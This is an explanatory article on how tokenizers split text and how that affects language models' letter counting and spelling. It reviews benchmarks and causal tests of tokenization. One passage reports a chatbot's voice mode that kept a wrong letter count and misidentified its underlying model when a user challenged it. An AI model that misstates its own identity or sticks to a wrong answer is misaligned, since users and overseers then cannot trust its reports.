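# Tokenization, the capability gaps it causes in language models, and how to measure capability when tools cover them

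## How a tokenizer turns text into what a model reads

"How many r's are in strawberry?" is the best-known example of a question that a child can answer but that language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, got wrong. The answer is three, but ChatGPT usually said two. In August 2024 the question was circulating on social media and in the press, and Language Log's *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* collected some of the posts and stories. *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* (legoktm, 2024) discussed an exchange in which a user asked about the two halves of the word separately. ChatGPT counted one r in "straw" and two in "berry", added them to get three, and then wrote that the whole word still had only two.

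This puzzled people because the same models could write essays and working programs, and most adults find questions about the letters in a word trivial. In *CharBench*, a large set of such questions, Uzan and Pinter (2025) also describe models as excelling at tasks that need a deep understanding of language but failing at menial tasks on its surface.

The usual explanation is tokenization. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens, which are often several characters long, and the model reads and writes each token as one unit. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) attributes the strawberry error to tokenization and treats the error as a thing of the recent past. Recent models do largely answer the original question correctly, but *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) reports that they still make mistakes on small variants of it. A model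 that miscounts letters may also be able to write a short program that counts them correctly. Anyone measuring what an AI system can do therefore has to ask how it produced its answers, whether right or wrong.

### From text to tokens and back

*Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* (Boman, 2026) describes the sequence of steps that produces a model's answer. First, the tokenizer replaces the text with a list of whole numbers, each the ID of one token in a fixed list called the vocabulary. The tokenizer for GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, splits the word "strawberry", when it appears on its own, into the tokens str, aw and berry, whose IDs legoktm gives as 496, 675 and 15717. The number 15717 does not indicate that berry contains two r's.

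The model then uses each ID to look up an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers adjusted during training. Tokens that occur in similar contexts end up with similar embeddings, so the embedding of "cat" is close to that of "dog". A forward pass, one run of the model's computation over the whole sequence, then produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. A selection rule picks either the token with the highest score or a random one, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be drawn. The software adds this token to the end of the sequence and starts another forward pass. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end of the answer or the output reaches a set limit. The tokenizer then turns the new IDs back into text.

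Later forward passes work from the list of token IDs, as Boman points out. So even after a model writes "strawberry" in its own answer, it receives the word as token IDs, not as letters.

### Byte-pair encoding

Most current language models use a tokenizer built by byte-pair encoding (BPE). The method began in 1994 as a way to compress data. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it for translation systems, which at the time had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 whole words and could not handle a word outside the list. BPE starts with single characters. It repeatedly finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a collection of text and merges that pair into a new unit.

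For example, suppose a toy collection contains "bear" five times, "pear" four times, "pea" three times and "ears" twice. The starting vocabulary is the six letters a, b, e, p, r and s. The pair e+a occurs in every word, so its count is 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 14, ahead of a+r with 11 and p+e with 7.

| Step | Pair merged | Occurrences | The four words after the merge | Total units in the collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
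| Start | none | – | b e a r, p e a r, p e a, e a r s | 53 |
| 1 | e + a | 14 | b ea r, p ea r, p ea, ea r s | 39 |
| 2 | ea + r | 11 | b ear, p ear, p ea, ear s | 28 |
| 3 | b + ear | 5 | bear, p ear, p ea, ear s | 23 |

Three merges cut the length of the collection by more than half, and the vocabulary has grown from six units to nine. (The version by Sennrich and colleagues also puts a mark at the end of every word. With that mark, the third merge would join "ear" to the mark, a pair that occurs nine times.)

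To encode new text, the tokenizer splits it into characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. "Bears" goes from b e a r s to b ea r s, then to b ear s, and ends as [bear, s]. "Spear" ends as [s, p, ear], because the third merge joins b and ear, and the word has no b. Both words contain an a, but the model doesn't receive it as a separate token in either. It is part of "bear" in the first and "ear" in the second, which are unrelated entries in the vocabulary. The letter a also has its own entry, which the tokenizer uses in "spar", where no merge applies and the result is [s, p, a, r]. Whether a model receives a letter separately therefore depends on the letters around it.

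### Pre-tokenization and the size of the vocabulary

Before BPE merges anything, a tokenizer cuts the text into pieces by a fixed rule, a step called pre-tokenization, and merges can happen only inside a piece. Sennrich and colleagues stopped merges at word boundaries. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (Karpathy and Turgutlu, 2025) explains the more elaborate rule used by GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. That rule separates letters, digits, punctuation and stretches of white space, and it splits off English endings such as the 's in "how's". As a result, "dog" and the full stop after it can never merge into one token, however often they occur together. The rule recognises 's only in lower case, so it splits "how's" and "HOW'S" differently, which OpenAI corrected for GPT-4. The same kind of rule determines how a long number is split into groups of digits, which matters for arithmetic.

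A tokenizer normally attaches a space to the word that follows it. OpenAI's guide to its public tokenizer, *How to count tokens with tiktoken*, shows "tiktoken is great!" split into "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!". This means " great" and "great" can be different tokens. Rabe and colleagues listed sixteen ways "strawberry" might appear in a text, with and without capitals, a leading space or a punctuation mark, and found that GPT-4's tokenizer uses 22 distinct tokens to represent them. After an opening bracket, the first token is "(str". The well-known split into "str", "aw" and "berry" applies to the bare lowercase word, and adding a leading space changes it.

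The vocabulary size is the number of starting units plus the number of merges. GPT-2 started from the 256 possible values of a byte, the unit in which computers store text. It used bytes because one to four of them can represent any character in any script, so it can encode any input. Adding 50,000 merges and one special token for the end of a document gave it a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. GPT-4 has about 100,000, and Barolo gives 50,000 to 200,000 as the typical range.

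Each developer trains its own tokenizer, so the same word splits differently from one model to the next. In *How Long Is a Piece of String?*, Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026) found that "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes nine tokens in Meta's early Llama models, six in GPT-5 and five in Google's Gemini. Developers also change tokenizers between versions. In *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that the tokenizer of Claude Opus 4.7 can turn the same text into up to 1.35 times as many tokens as before. Willison also quotes an increase of about 30% for the later Claude Sonnet 5 over Sonnet 4.6.

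An explanation of an error therefore has to use the tokenizer of the model that made it. The strawberry example doesn't quite do this. legoktm reproduced the wrong answer with GPT-4o, but the three familiar token IDs come from GPT-4's encoding, and OpenAI lists a different one for GPT-4o. The IDs still illustrate the principle, but they are not what GPT-4o received.

### Why developers accept tokens

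Feeding a model single characters instead of tokens would show it the letters that tokens hide, but it would take much more computation. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, the computation for each token draws on all the tokens before it, so the number of pairs to process grows with the square of the text's length. By a common rule of thumb, a token is about four characters, so a text split into single characters is about four times as long and has about sixteen times as many pairs. Generating text is also slower, because each character needs its own forward pass. Roberts and colleagues show that the rule of thumb is crude, because the ratio varies widely with the tokenizer and the kind of text, but ordinary prose is clearly longer in characters than in tokens.

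According to Rabe and colleagues, models that work on characters can match or exceed the quality of models that work on tokens when both train on the same data, but they need much more computation.

Whole words would give the shortest sequences, but no list of words is ever complete, because new names and technical terms appear all the time and languages like German form compounds freely. BPE falls between the two extremes, giving each common word its own token and splitting rare words into pieces already in the vocabulary. This works well for most uses of language models, but it makes the few tasks that depend on single characters harder.

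### Canonical and non-canonical tokenization

A BPE tokenizer always produces the same token sequence for the same text, and that sequence is the text's canonical tokenization. The vocabulary usually also allows other, non-canonical sequences that decode to exactly the same text. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "cat" with a space before it, which could be a single token, the space followed by "cat", or the space followed by "c" and "at".

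With the toy vocabulary, "bears" has one canonical tokenization, [bear, s], and three others: [b, ear, s], [b, ea, r, s] and [b, e, a, r, s]. A tokenization is canonical if decoding it into text and running the tokenizer on that text returns the same sequence. [b, ear, s] decodes to "bears", which the tokenizer encodes as [bear, s], so [b, ear, s] is not canonical. A word of n letters can be cut in 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways, sixteen for "bears", and every cut whose pieces are all in the vocabulary is a tokenization. The number of alternatives grows exponentially with the length of the text.

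A non-canonical tokenization changes how a text is divided into tokens but not the text itself, so it is useful for testing whether the tokenizer causes a failure. Putting hyphens or spaces between the letters of a word often makes the tokenizer produce single letters, but it changes the text.

### What tokenization hides and what it keeps

It is tempting to conclude that a model cannot count letters because the letters are gone. Boman gives a short proof that the information is still there. Write #r(x) for the number of times the letter r occurs in x. If a text consists of the tokens z₁, z₂, …, zₙ joined end to end, then

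#r(text) = #r(z₁) + #r(z₂) + … + #r(zₙ).

Every r in the text lies inside exactly one token, so adding up the tokens misses none and counts none twice. For "strawberry" in GPT-4's split the sum is 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. (Boman states the result for plain ASCII characters, a set that includes the unaccented English letters. Each of these takes up one byte, so a token boundary cannot run through the middle of it, as it can with an accented letter or a Chinese character.)

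Tokenization still allows a model to count letters in principle. The vocabulary is finite, so the model could store how many times each letter appears in each token and add up the counts. For 100,000 tokens and 26 letters, this table would have 2.6 million entries, most of them zero, which is small compared with the many billions of parameters in large models.

The proposition leaves open whether any trained model has learned such a table, or uses it when a question requires it. Learning it is harder than it looks, because ordinary text rarely states how a word is spelled, and what a model learns about one token does not automatically carry over to related tokens. Rabe and colleagues count eleven entries for "apple" in GPT-4's vocabulary, which differ in features such as capitals and leading spaces, and a model has to learn the spelling of each. In *The Strawberry Problem*, Cosma, Ruseti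 and colleagues trained models on 19 artificial character tasks and found that the ability to solve them emerges suddenly and only late in training. That pattern is consistent with spelling information being present but hard to extract, since no amount of training would have helped if tokenization had destroyed it.

Rabe and colleagues also tried giving models more direct access to spelling. They mixed a code for each token's first sixteen bytes and their order into its embedding, and trained models with and without this code on the same data. In models of roughly 800 million parameters, small by current standards, accuracy at counting a letter in a word rose from 12.6% to 27.4%. Both models scored zero at writing a word backwards. Most of the counting answers were still wrong, which suggests that a model has to learn the counting as well as the spelling. The 2024 exchange about "straw" and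 "berry" also suggests this, though it is only one conversation. ChatGPT produced both counts and their correct sum, then gave a different total for the whole word.

Researchers disagree about how much tokenization contributes to such failures. Uzan and Pinter cite earlier studies that call it crucial and others that call it insignificant.

### Reasoning, tools, scaffolds and systems

Users have several ways round the problem, and they change what a test measures.

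Reasoning, also called chain of thought, is the text a model writes before its answer. If the model first spells out a word as s, t, r, a, w and so on, the letters enter its token sequence, usually as separate tokens, and later forward passes can use them. The spelling may contain mistakes, and Boman notes that later computation may not use the reasoning.

A tool is a program that the model can call, such as a web search or a code interpreter, which runs code the model writes. legoktm asked ChatGPT to write and then run a Python program to count the r's in a word. Python works on characters, so the model only has to understand the question, copy the word correctly and write the code.

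A scaffold, called a "harness" in some papers, consists of the prompts and tools around a model and the code that controls them. The model only produces tokens. When those tokens form a request to run a program, the scaffold runs the program and adds the result to the model's token sequence.

A system is a model together with its scaffold, and it is normally what the public uses. The difference can be hard to see from outside. In a video that circulated in September 2026, ChatGPT's voice mode counted three e's in "seventeen", which has four, and kept to that count after spelling the word aloud. Landymore (2026), in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*, reports that the chatbot said its underlying model was GPT-6. An OpenAI employee then explained that voice mode still ran an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can pass a question to a more powerful model but had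 not done so in this case. The error is evidence about the product as OpenAI had set it up that week, but not about GPT-6. It is also weak evidence about text tokenizers, since the user asked the question aloud.

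## Measuring failures at spelling and letter counting

On 28 April 2026, the official ChatGPT account on X announced that the chatbot could now count the r's in "strawberry". TechRadar (2026) reported that users could still get a wrong answer by asking about "cranberry". The model may have answered correctly about "strawberry" only because this famous question was in its training data, and one wrong answer about "cranberry" isn't enough to estimate an error rate. A measurement should test many words, using questions that a model can't answer well by guessing or from memory.

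Early benchmarks covered parts of the problem. According to Uzan and Pinter, LMentry (Efrat, Honovich and Levy) asks mainly about a word's first or last letter, and CUTE (Edman, Schmid and Fraser) mostly uses frequent words that form a single token. Neither helps much in comparing words that a tokenizer splits in different ways.

*TASE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is broader, with 35,927 questions on ten tasks in English, Chinese and Korean. OpenAI's o3, the best of about 30 models, averaged 65.6%, while native speakers averaged 89.2%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat people at counting how often an item occurs in a text, scoring 98.9% to their 89.1%. The task closest to spelling is counting the components of a written unit, where Gemini 2.5 Pro led the models with 77.7%, against 98.2% for people. But a component can be a letter in an English word, a building block of a Chinese character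 or a letter in a Korean syllable, and the score combines all three, so it can't be used as a measure of English spelling.

### Choosing the words and the answers

Most letters in most words occur only once. A program that always answers "one" would be right for seven of the eight different letters in "strawberry". Some models behave much like this program. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) found that models in the Gemma and Qwen families overwhelmingly gave one fixed answer, usually "1", while Llama models spread their answers almost evenly over the possible counts. Several models scored close to the 33% expected from random guessing on that test. The same Gemma and Qwen models would have looked competent on a test that mostly asked about letters occurring once.

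The remedy is to make each answer correct equally often at every word length, because longer words tend to have more repeated letters. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) describes a careful version that uses words of six to nine letters and answers of one, two or three. Each of the twelve combinations of length and answer has 66 questions, for 792 in all. Every word also has exactly two fewer distinct letters than total letters.

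The last condition makes it harder to score well without the spelling. The study tested predictors that were given one property of a question but not the spelling. When the design matched only word length, a predictor given the amount of repetition in the word scored 0.594. With repetition also held constant, it scored 0.271, the same as always giving the most common answer. A predictor given which letters the word contains, but not how often each appears, still scored 0.404. Even a carefully balanced test therefore leaves some room for guessing, so its report should include the score that guessing would get.

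Memorisation is harder to rule out with real words, so a good test also includes nonsense strings. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) mat
ched every English word with a string of random letters of the same length. A model can't have memorised the answer for such a string. But random strings also contain few of the common letter sequences that BPE merges, so they break into more and shorter tokens than words do. A difference in accuracy between words and random strings can therefore come from familiarity or from tokenization, and an evaluator needs a record of the tokens to begin separating the two.

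A test also needs many different words, not just many questions. A letter-counting check in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) made 6,000 calls to six models but used only five items: "raspberry", three invented words and a word that doesn't contain the letter in question. The last of these is worth copying, because it catches models that assume the letter must be there. Asking each item 100 times in each setting shows how consistently a model answers those five, but not how it handles other words. If a test uses n different words and the model's true accuracy is p, the standard error of the score is about

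√(p(1 − p)/n).

For 200 words and an accuracy of 90%, this is about two percentage points, so scores of 86% and 94% would both be unsurprising.

### Scoring the answers and recording the conditions

Letter questions are easy to score exactly because each has one correct answer, which a line of code can compute. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* reports that models often list the letters correctly in their reasoning and then give the wrong total, so only the final answer should be scored. The same check matches whole words and numbers, so that the 3 in "31" doesn't count as a three. Larni and colleagues also report a second score that accepts answers within one of the correct count, which is useful for finding near misses as long as it is kept separate from the main score.

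Evaluations should also count missing answers separately from wrong ones. In one SyntaxBench task, the model has to say whether a string is a palindrome, meaning that it reads the same backwards. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-32B, a reasoning model, fell from 95.0% with no worked examples in the prompt to 85.0% with four. In the four-example run, 14.8% of the requests ended in an inference error, and these were scored as wrong answers. Nearly all the answers the model did return were correct, so the drop is weak evidence that the examples made it worse at the task.

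The record should also contain the exact model, the token sequence of each test word, the number of reasoning tokens and any tool calls. The token sequence must come from that model's own tokenizer. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (Fu, Ferrando and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4o's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into st, raw and berry. A chatbot can misidentify which model it is, as in the voice-mode video that Landymore reported on.

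To test a model alone, the evaluator has to switch off tools, preferably by calling the model directly rather than through a chat product that may add them. Reasoning can be on or off, but the two settings measure different things and need separate scores.

### Counting a letter and finding its position

CharBench, which Uzan and Pinter published in conference proceedings in March 2026, follows many of these rules on a large scale. They sampled 175,000 strings from ordinary text, spread evenly over lengths from four to ten characters, and tested seven models from 2023 to 2025, all with public tokenizers. They prompted each model to answer with only a number, which left no room for written reasoning, and counted only exact matches as correct. Positions in a string start at 0.

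| Task | Example | Correct answer | Average accuracy | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count a given letter | s in "mississippi" | 4 | 77.3% | 89.5% |
| Count the different letters | "balloon" | 5 | 48.0% | 65.5% |
| Find the first occurrence | e in "cheese" | 2 | 43.6% | 64.7% |
| Find the last occurrence | n in "cinnamon" | 7 | 32.4% | 63.1% |

The strawberry question belongs to the first task, which was the easiest of the four. Average accuracy was 45 points lower on the hardest task, finding the last occurrence of a letter.

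Part of that gap probably comes from guessing. The correct count of a letter is usually small, while a position in a ten-letter string can be anything from 0 to 9. Uzan and Pinter balanced the lengths of the strings but don't mention balancing the answers. Mistral-7B beat the ten times larger Llama-3.3-70B by ten points at counting letters, yet it found the last occurrence only 15.9% of the time. Its counting accuracy also fell steeply as the correct count rose, as would be expected if it often answered "one".

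On the position tasks, models tended to place the last occurrence too far to the right, possibly because they started counting at 1 despite the instruction. Some of the weaker models, such as GPT-3.5, were also much more accurate when the letter was near the end of the word, so they may have been guessing positions there. These effects make the 45-point difference a poor estimate of how much harder it is to locate a letter than to count it. They don't fully explain the low scores, since even GPT-4o gave the wrong position in more than a third of cases.

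Models do even worse when they have to locate positions in a long text. In SyntaxBench's most difficult task, the model receives a document of 200 to 500 words and two character positions, and must return the exact text between them. The English documents average 2,128 characters, and one line of code can extract the right passage from any of them. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model (anyone can download its parameters), had the best score with four worked examples, 6.75%, and scored slightly higher, 7.4%, with none. No other model scored above 0.5% with four examples. About a fifth of GPT-OSS-20B's requests in the four-example run ended in errors, but excluding them would raise its score only to about 9%.

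### Which words cause errors

Uzan and Pinter used Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, to compare each model's right and wrong answers with properties of the word and its tokens. A negative value means accuracy tends to fall as the property increases, and a value near 0 means little or no linear relation. In the table, the first number is the average over the seven models, and the number in brackets is for GPT-4o.

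| Task | Word length | Size of the correct answer | Number of tokens in the word | Length of the token with the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count a given letter | −0.209 (−0.099) | −0.307 (−0.340) | −0.048 (0.009) | – |
| Count the different letters | −0.383 (−0.301) | −0.233 (−0.099) | −0.143 (−0.108) | – |
| Find the first occurrence | −0.185 (−0.136) | −0.306 (−0.170) | 0.000 (0.059) | −0.230 (−0.245) |
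| Find the last occurrence | −0.185 (−0.180) | 0.071 (−0.126) | −0.039 (0.020) | −0.148 (−0.259) |

For counting a letter, how often the letter occurs matters most, and the number of tokens hardly matters. For finding a letter, GPT-4o's errors correlate most strongly with the length of the token that contains it, and Uzan and Pinter conclude that longer tokens obscure the positions of their characters. This fits how tokenizers work, since a model that receives "berry" as one token has to produce the order of five letters that it doesn't receive separately. But the correlation is modest, at −0.259, and accounts for about 7% of the variation in whether GPT-4o was right.

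Fu and colleagues argued in 2024 that tokenization was not the main cause of counting errors. They asked eight models to count how many times each letter appears in each of 10,000 English words. Most models made at least one mistake on more than half of the words, and GPT-4o, the best of them, did so on 17%. Word frequency made almost no difference. Errors correlated most strongly with repetition, measured as the number of letters in a word minus the number of different letters. The rank correlations for repetition ranged from 0.45 to 0.72 across the models, compared with 0.40 to 0.59 for word length and 0.14 to 0.30 for the number of tokens.

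Part of the effect of length comes from their scoring. They marked a word wrong if the model miscounted any of its letters, and longer words offer more chances to do so. If a model counted each letter correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would get every count right in 0.95⁴, or 81%, of words with four different letters, but only 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, of words with ten.

The results for single letters avoid this problem and support the same conclusion. Models seldom reported letters that were not in the word, and they usually counted a letter correctly if it occurred once. Errors were much more common when it occurred twice or more, and most of the wrong answers were too low. SyntaxBench similarly suggests that newer models find it much easier to detect a letter than to count it. When Larni and colleagues asked whether a string contained a given letter and included four examples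 in the prompt, all five models that they ran with reasoning switched on were right at least 98% of the time.

Fu and colleagues then looked at letters that occur exactly twice. The two copies can be in the same token, like the r's in "berry", or in different tokens, like the b's in "unbelievable", which GPT-4o's tokenizer splits into un, bel and ievable. Error rates were similar in both cases, and they take this as evidence that the difficulty lies in counting, not in tokenization. The comparison shows that sharing a token makes little difference, but it can't show how well the models would count if they received every letter separately, because in both cases the letters are usually inside longer tokens. Testing that requires tokenizing the same text in different ways.

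### Do more tokens make a word harder?

Larni and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite, that tokenization strongly affects accuracy. They tested eight open-weight models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. In their counting task, models count all the characters in a string, not how often one letter occurs. English words averaged 3.17 characters per token and random strings 1.89. Without thinking, and with no examples in the prompt, accuracy on English words fell from 97.7% for one-token words to 46.2% for words of six or more tokens. With thinking, it fell from 100% to 75%.

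This decline is weak evidence that tokenization is the cause, because words with more tokens are also longer. Larni and colleagues made the random strings as long as the English words overall, but they did not hold length constant when they grouped the words by number of tokens. The correct answer in this task is the word's length, so words with more tokens also have larger answers. A model that counted long strings less accurately would show the same decline, regardless of its tokenizer.

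The pattern also fits badly with the idea that tokens cause errors by hiding characters. A one-token word hides all the boundaries between its characters, yet these words were the easiest, and the models got 43 of the 44 right in non-thinking mode. Perhaps they had learned the lengths of common words in this group, such as "getter" and "terminal".

Two other pieces of evidence in the paper have similar weaknesses. Scores were higher on random strings than on English words with the same number of tokens, but the random strings were probably also shorter. On average, three tokens hold about 9.5 characters of English and 5.7 of a random string. The paper also traces nearly all off-by-one errors to tokens of several characters, as when Google's Gemma4-31B gave the length of "undeclared" as 11 instead of 10. But the tokenizer splits that word into unde, cl and ared, which all have several characters,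 so the error could not have been traced to any other kind of token.

The comparison between all the English words and all the random strings is stronger because their lengths match. Larni and colleagues made 197 such comparisons across models, tasks and settings. After correction for the number of tests, 25 showed a significant difference, and the random strings were easier in 23 of those. The other 172 showed no significant difference. In the string-length task with four examples and no thinking, Qwen3.5-9B scored 79.0% on English words and 97.0% on random strings. If unfamiliar text were the main difficulty, the random strings should have been harder. Their shorter tokens are a plausible explanation for why they were sometimes easier, but random strings also differ from words in their letters and in what the model has learned about them.

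Word length largely explains the apparent conflict with CharBench. A word with more tokens is usually longer, which makes it harder, but among words of the same length, more tokens means shorter tokens, which may make the letters easier to recover. These two effects may roughly cancel out in CharBench, which uses strings of at most ten characters, spread evenly over the lengths. SyntaxBench draws on a dictionary with longer words, such as "osphresiology", and asks for their length, so the effect of word length can dominate.

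A better analysis would estimate the effects together, for example with

log-odds of a correct answer = a + b × length + c × number of tokens + d × correct answer.

The coefficient c is the effect of an extra token when word length and the answer stay the same. All the coefficients can be estimated from a letter-counting test with varied words. In a string-length test, b and d can't be separated because the answer is the length, but c could still be estimated from words of equal length with different numbers of tokens.

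Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, tested how the number of tokens affects a different task, counting the items in a list. They gave seven models lists of 3 to 15 words or strings. Random strings had about four times as many tokens per item as common words, but all seven models did better on them, by 7 to 24 percentage points. Qwen 2.5-32B, for example, rose from 70% to 92%. The researchers acknowledge that the random strings were also more distinctive, which may have made them easier to keep apart. The result shows that more tokens per item don't always make list items harder to count.

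The mistakes also suggest that the tokenizer isn't the cause. On lists of common words, Qwen 2.5-32B was right every time for ten items but only 5% of the time for eleven, and for lists with an odd number of items it often answered with a nearby even number. An eleventh word adds only one or a few tokens, so the number of tokens can hardly explain such a drop. Other models made different mistakes on the same lists. When the researchers had three of the models write out the items before giving the total, accuracy rose to 97% or more. These models could count the items step by step but often failed when they had to give the total at once. Counting letters is harder because the model must first recover them from the tokens, but the study shows that counting can fail even without that step.

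### Turning reasoning on and off

Reasoning lets a model spell out a word before it counts the letters, but its effect in SyntaxBench was mixed. On the palindrome task, reasoning raised Qwen3.6-27B's score from 91.9% to 95.5% when the prompt had no examples, but lowered it from 95.2% to 88.6% when the prompt had four. All of these answers were readable, so the drop, unlike DeepSeek-R1's, was a real loss of accuracy. Most of the errors were true palindromes that the model failed to recognise.

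The comparisons for two other models are less informative. Gemma4-31B scored almost the same in both modes on most tasks, and Larni and colleagues infer that reasoning added nothing useful. But their log has zero reasoning tokens for Gemma in thinking mode, so either the model did not reason or the software did not record it. The second is possible, because the log also has zeros for GPT-OSS-20B, which they ran only in thinking mode. DeepSeek-R1, as the paper states, still reasoned in the "non-thinking" setting, which only turned off the recording. Both of its runs therefore included reasoning, and an evaluator who relied on the names of the settings would have mislabeled one of them.

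### The strongest models of late 2026

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published letter-counting benchmark results for GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4 running without tools. The newest models CharBench tests are more than a year old, and SyntaxBench leaves out closed models and any model with more than 32 billion parameters.

Older scores are a poor guide to how the newest models would perform. Within the Qwen3.5 family, accuracy at giving the length of a string rose from 69.8% with 2 billion parameters to 88.0% with 9 billion and 95.8% with 27 billion. Qwen3.6-27B, with thinking and four examples, got all 400 strings right. SyntaxBench therefore no longer separates the best models on that task, though extracting a passage by position remained almost impossible for all of them. Anyone who needs a figure for one of the newest closed models will have to run the test, and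 should first check whether the provider lets users turn reasoning off and see how many reasoning tokens the model used.

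## Testing whether the tokenizer causes a failure

A correlation between tokenization and errors can't show that tokenization causes the errors, because controlling for word length and similar properties still leaves others that nobody measured. In *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025), Pawar, Apte and colleagues gave four models seven ordinary language tasks and scored how badly the tokenizer had broken up the words in each input. On their best measure, the inputs that a model got wrong had significantly worse scores in 17 of 28 combinations of model and dataset. They claim only a correlation and describe bad tokenization as a weak cause among many.

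To test whether the tokenizer causes a failure, an evaluator has to change the tokenization and see whether the errors change. The weakest method is to put spaces or other separators between the letters. Anyone with a chatbot can try this, but it changes the text as well as the tokens. A stronger method is to give the model a different token sequence for the same text, which requires software that accepts token IDs. The strongest is to train models that differ only in how they receive text, which requires the computing power to train a model.

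### Stage sensitivity

Boman defines a measure, called stage sensitivity, for comparing such interventions. It asks how much the error rate changes when an evaluator alters one stage of the path from text to answer. For an intervention at stage j,

Δⱼ = E[error before the intervention] − E[error after the intervention],

where the error is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and E is the average over the questions. If a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong before the change and 25 wrong after it, Δ is 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15. The system is sensitive to the intervention if Δ is not zero, and a negative value means that the change made things worse. If the model picks its tokens partly at random, the evaluator also has to average over repeated runs.

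The same formula works for other stages. An evaluator can alter the model's activations, change the rule that selects the next token, or insert correct or corrupted reasoning before the answer.

A positive Δ does not identify a single root cause. Suppose a model miscounts letters only when the letters are inside longer tokens and the model has no room to write down a running count. Either splitting the tokens or allowing reasoning would then remove every error, so each intervention would have a Δ equal to the whole error rate, even though neither stage is the only cause. A model may instead need both changes, in which case either one alone does little. Changing the tokens also changes every computation that follows, so the improvement may come from a later stage that works better with the new input.

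### Separators between the letters

Zhang, Cao and You ran an early test with separators in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024). They generated random strings of a's and b's and asked GPT-4o mini to count one of the letters, with tools switched off. In the plain format, the tokenizer merged the letters into groups. In the most separated format, each letter was in quotation marks and followed by a comma, so each letter became its own token. In the runs with reasoning, they prompted the model to keep a running count. Each figure in the table is the model's accuracy at counting a's in 1,000 strings.

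| Length of the string | Format | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 letters | plain | 30.1% | 45.7% |
| 10–20 letters | separated | 50.7% | 96.8% |
| 30–40 letters | plain | 6.4% | 2.0% |
| 30–40 letters | separated | 7.9% | 56.1% |

On the longer strings, separating the letters raised accuracy by only 1.5 points without reasoning but by 54.1 points with it. Reasoning without separated letters lowered accuracy from 6.4% to 2.0%. The model needed both changes to improve substantially, so the Δ for tokenization depends heavily on whether the evaluator allows reasoning.

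A likely explanation is that a single forward pass has a fixed number of layers and can't update a count forty times. Reasoning removes that limit, but only if the model can identify the next letter. On the long plain strings, all of GPT-4o mini's wrong counts of the letter "a" with reasoning on were too low, which is consistent with the model missing letters inside longer tokens.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet also improved. When it used reasoning to count a's in the longer strings, its accuracy was 50.6% in the plain format, 91.4% with commas alone, and 87.3% with both commas and quotation marks, even though that last format gave the cleanest tokens. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the quotation marks made the reasoning too long. In another test, with strings of 80 to 100 letters in the most separated format, accuracy was 61.6% for z and 51.9% for e. Both letters had their own tokens,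 so something other than token boundaries made e harder to count.

Separators make the text longer and turn a word into something like a list, so an improvement with this method could come from the list format as well as from the tokens. Boman therefore recommends describing separated letters as an aid to the model, not as another tokenization of the same input. Gains on random strings may also differ from gains on real words, because random strings have no meaning for the separators to obscure.

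### Other token sequences for the same text

Zheng and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the token IDs without changing the text. They gave Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the same questions in canonical tokens and in character-level tokens, where every letter is a separate token. The counting task used 1,001 words that normally form a single token, and the letter to count was always the most frequent one in the word. In the acronym task, the model had to write five words whose first letters matched a random string. In the code task, it had to choose which of four descriptions fitted a piece of code. The CUTE benchmark combines spelling and letter editing with similar edits to whole words.

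| Task | Canonical tokens | Character-level tokens | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting a letter | 66.5% | 73.5% | +7.0 |
| Writing words for an acronym | 49.7% | 57.4% | +7.7 |
| Describing code | 68.6% | 82.9% | +14.3 |
| CUTE | 68.0% | 52.7% | −15.3 |

(On addition and subtraction, regrouping the digits without splitting them all apart raised accuracy from 36.5% to 70.2%.)

The counting result is the cleanest evidence that tokenization contributes to errors like miscounting the letters in "strawberry" in an ordinary model. With about 1,000 words, the standard error of each score is roughly 1.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the seven-point gain. The text was identical, so the list format can't explain it either.

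But Llama still miscounted in 26.5% of the words when it received every letter separately, down from 33.5%. It may be bad at counting, as Fu and colleagues argued from the errors on repeated letters, or the unusual tokens may have caused new errors while removing old ones.

There is good evidence that unfamiliar tokens cause some confusion. Llama's training used canonical tokens, so it included almost no words split into single letters. When Zheng and colleagues asked Llama to repeat words given as character-level tokens, it got 92.0% right. They then showed it two versions of a word, one with a real spelling mistake and one spelled correctly but split into character-level tokens, and asked which was misspelled. It chose correctly 55.8% of the time, only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. Apparently it recognised nearly all the words but took the unusual tokens for misspellings.

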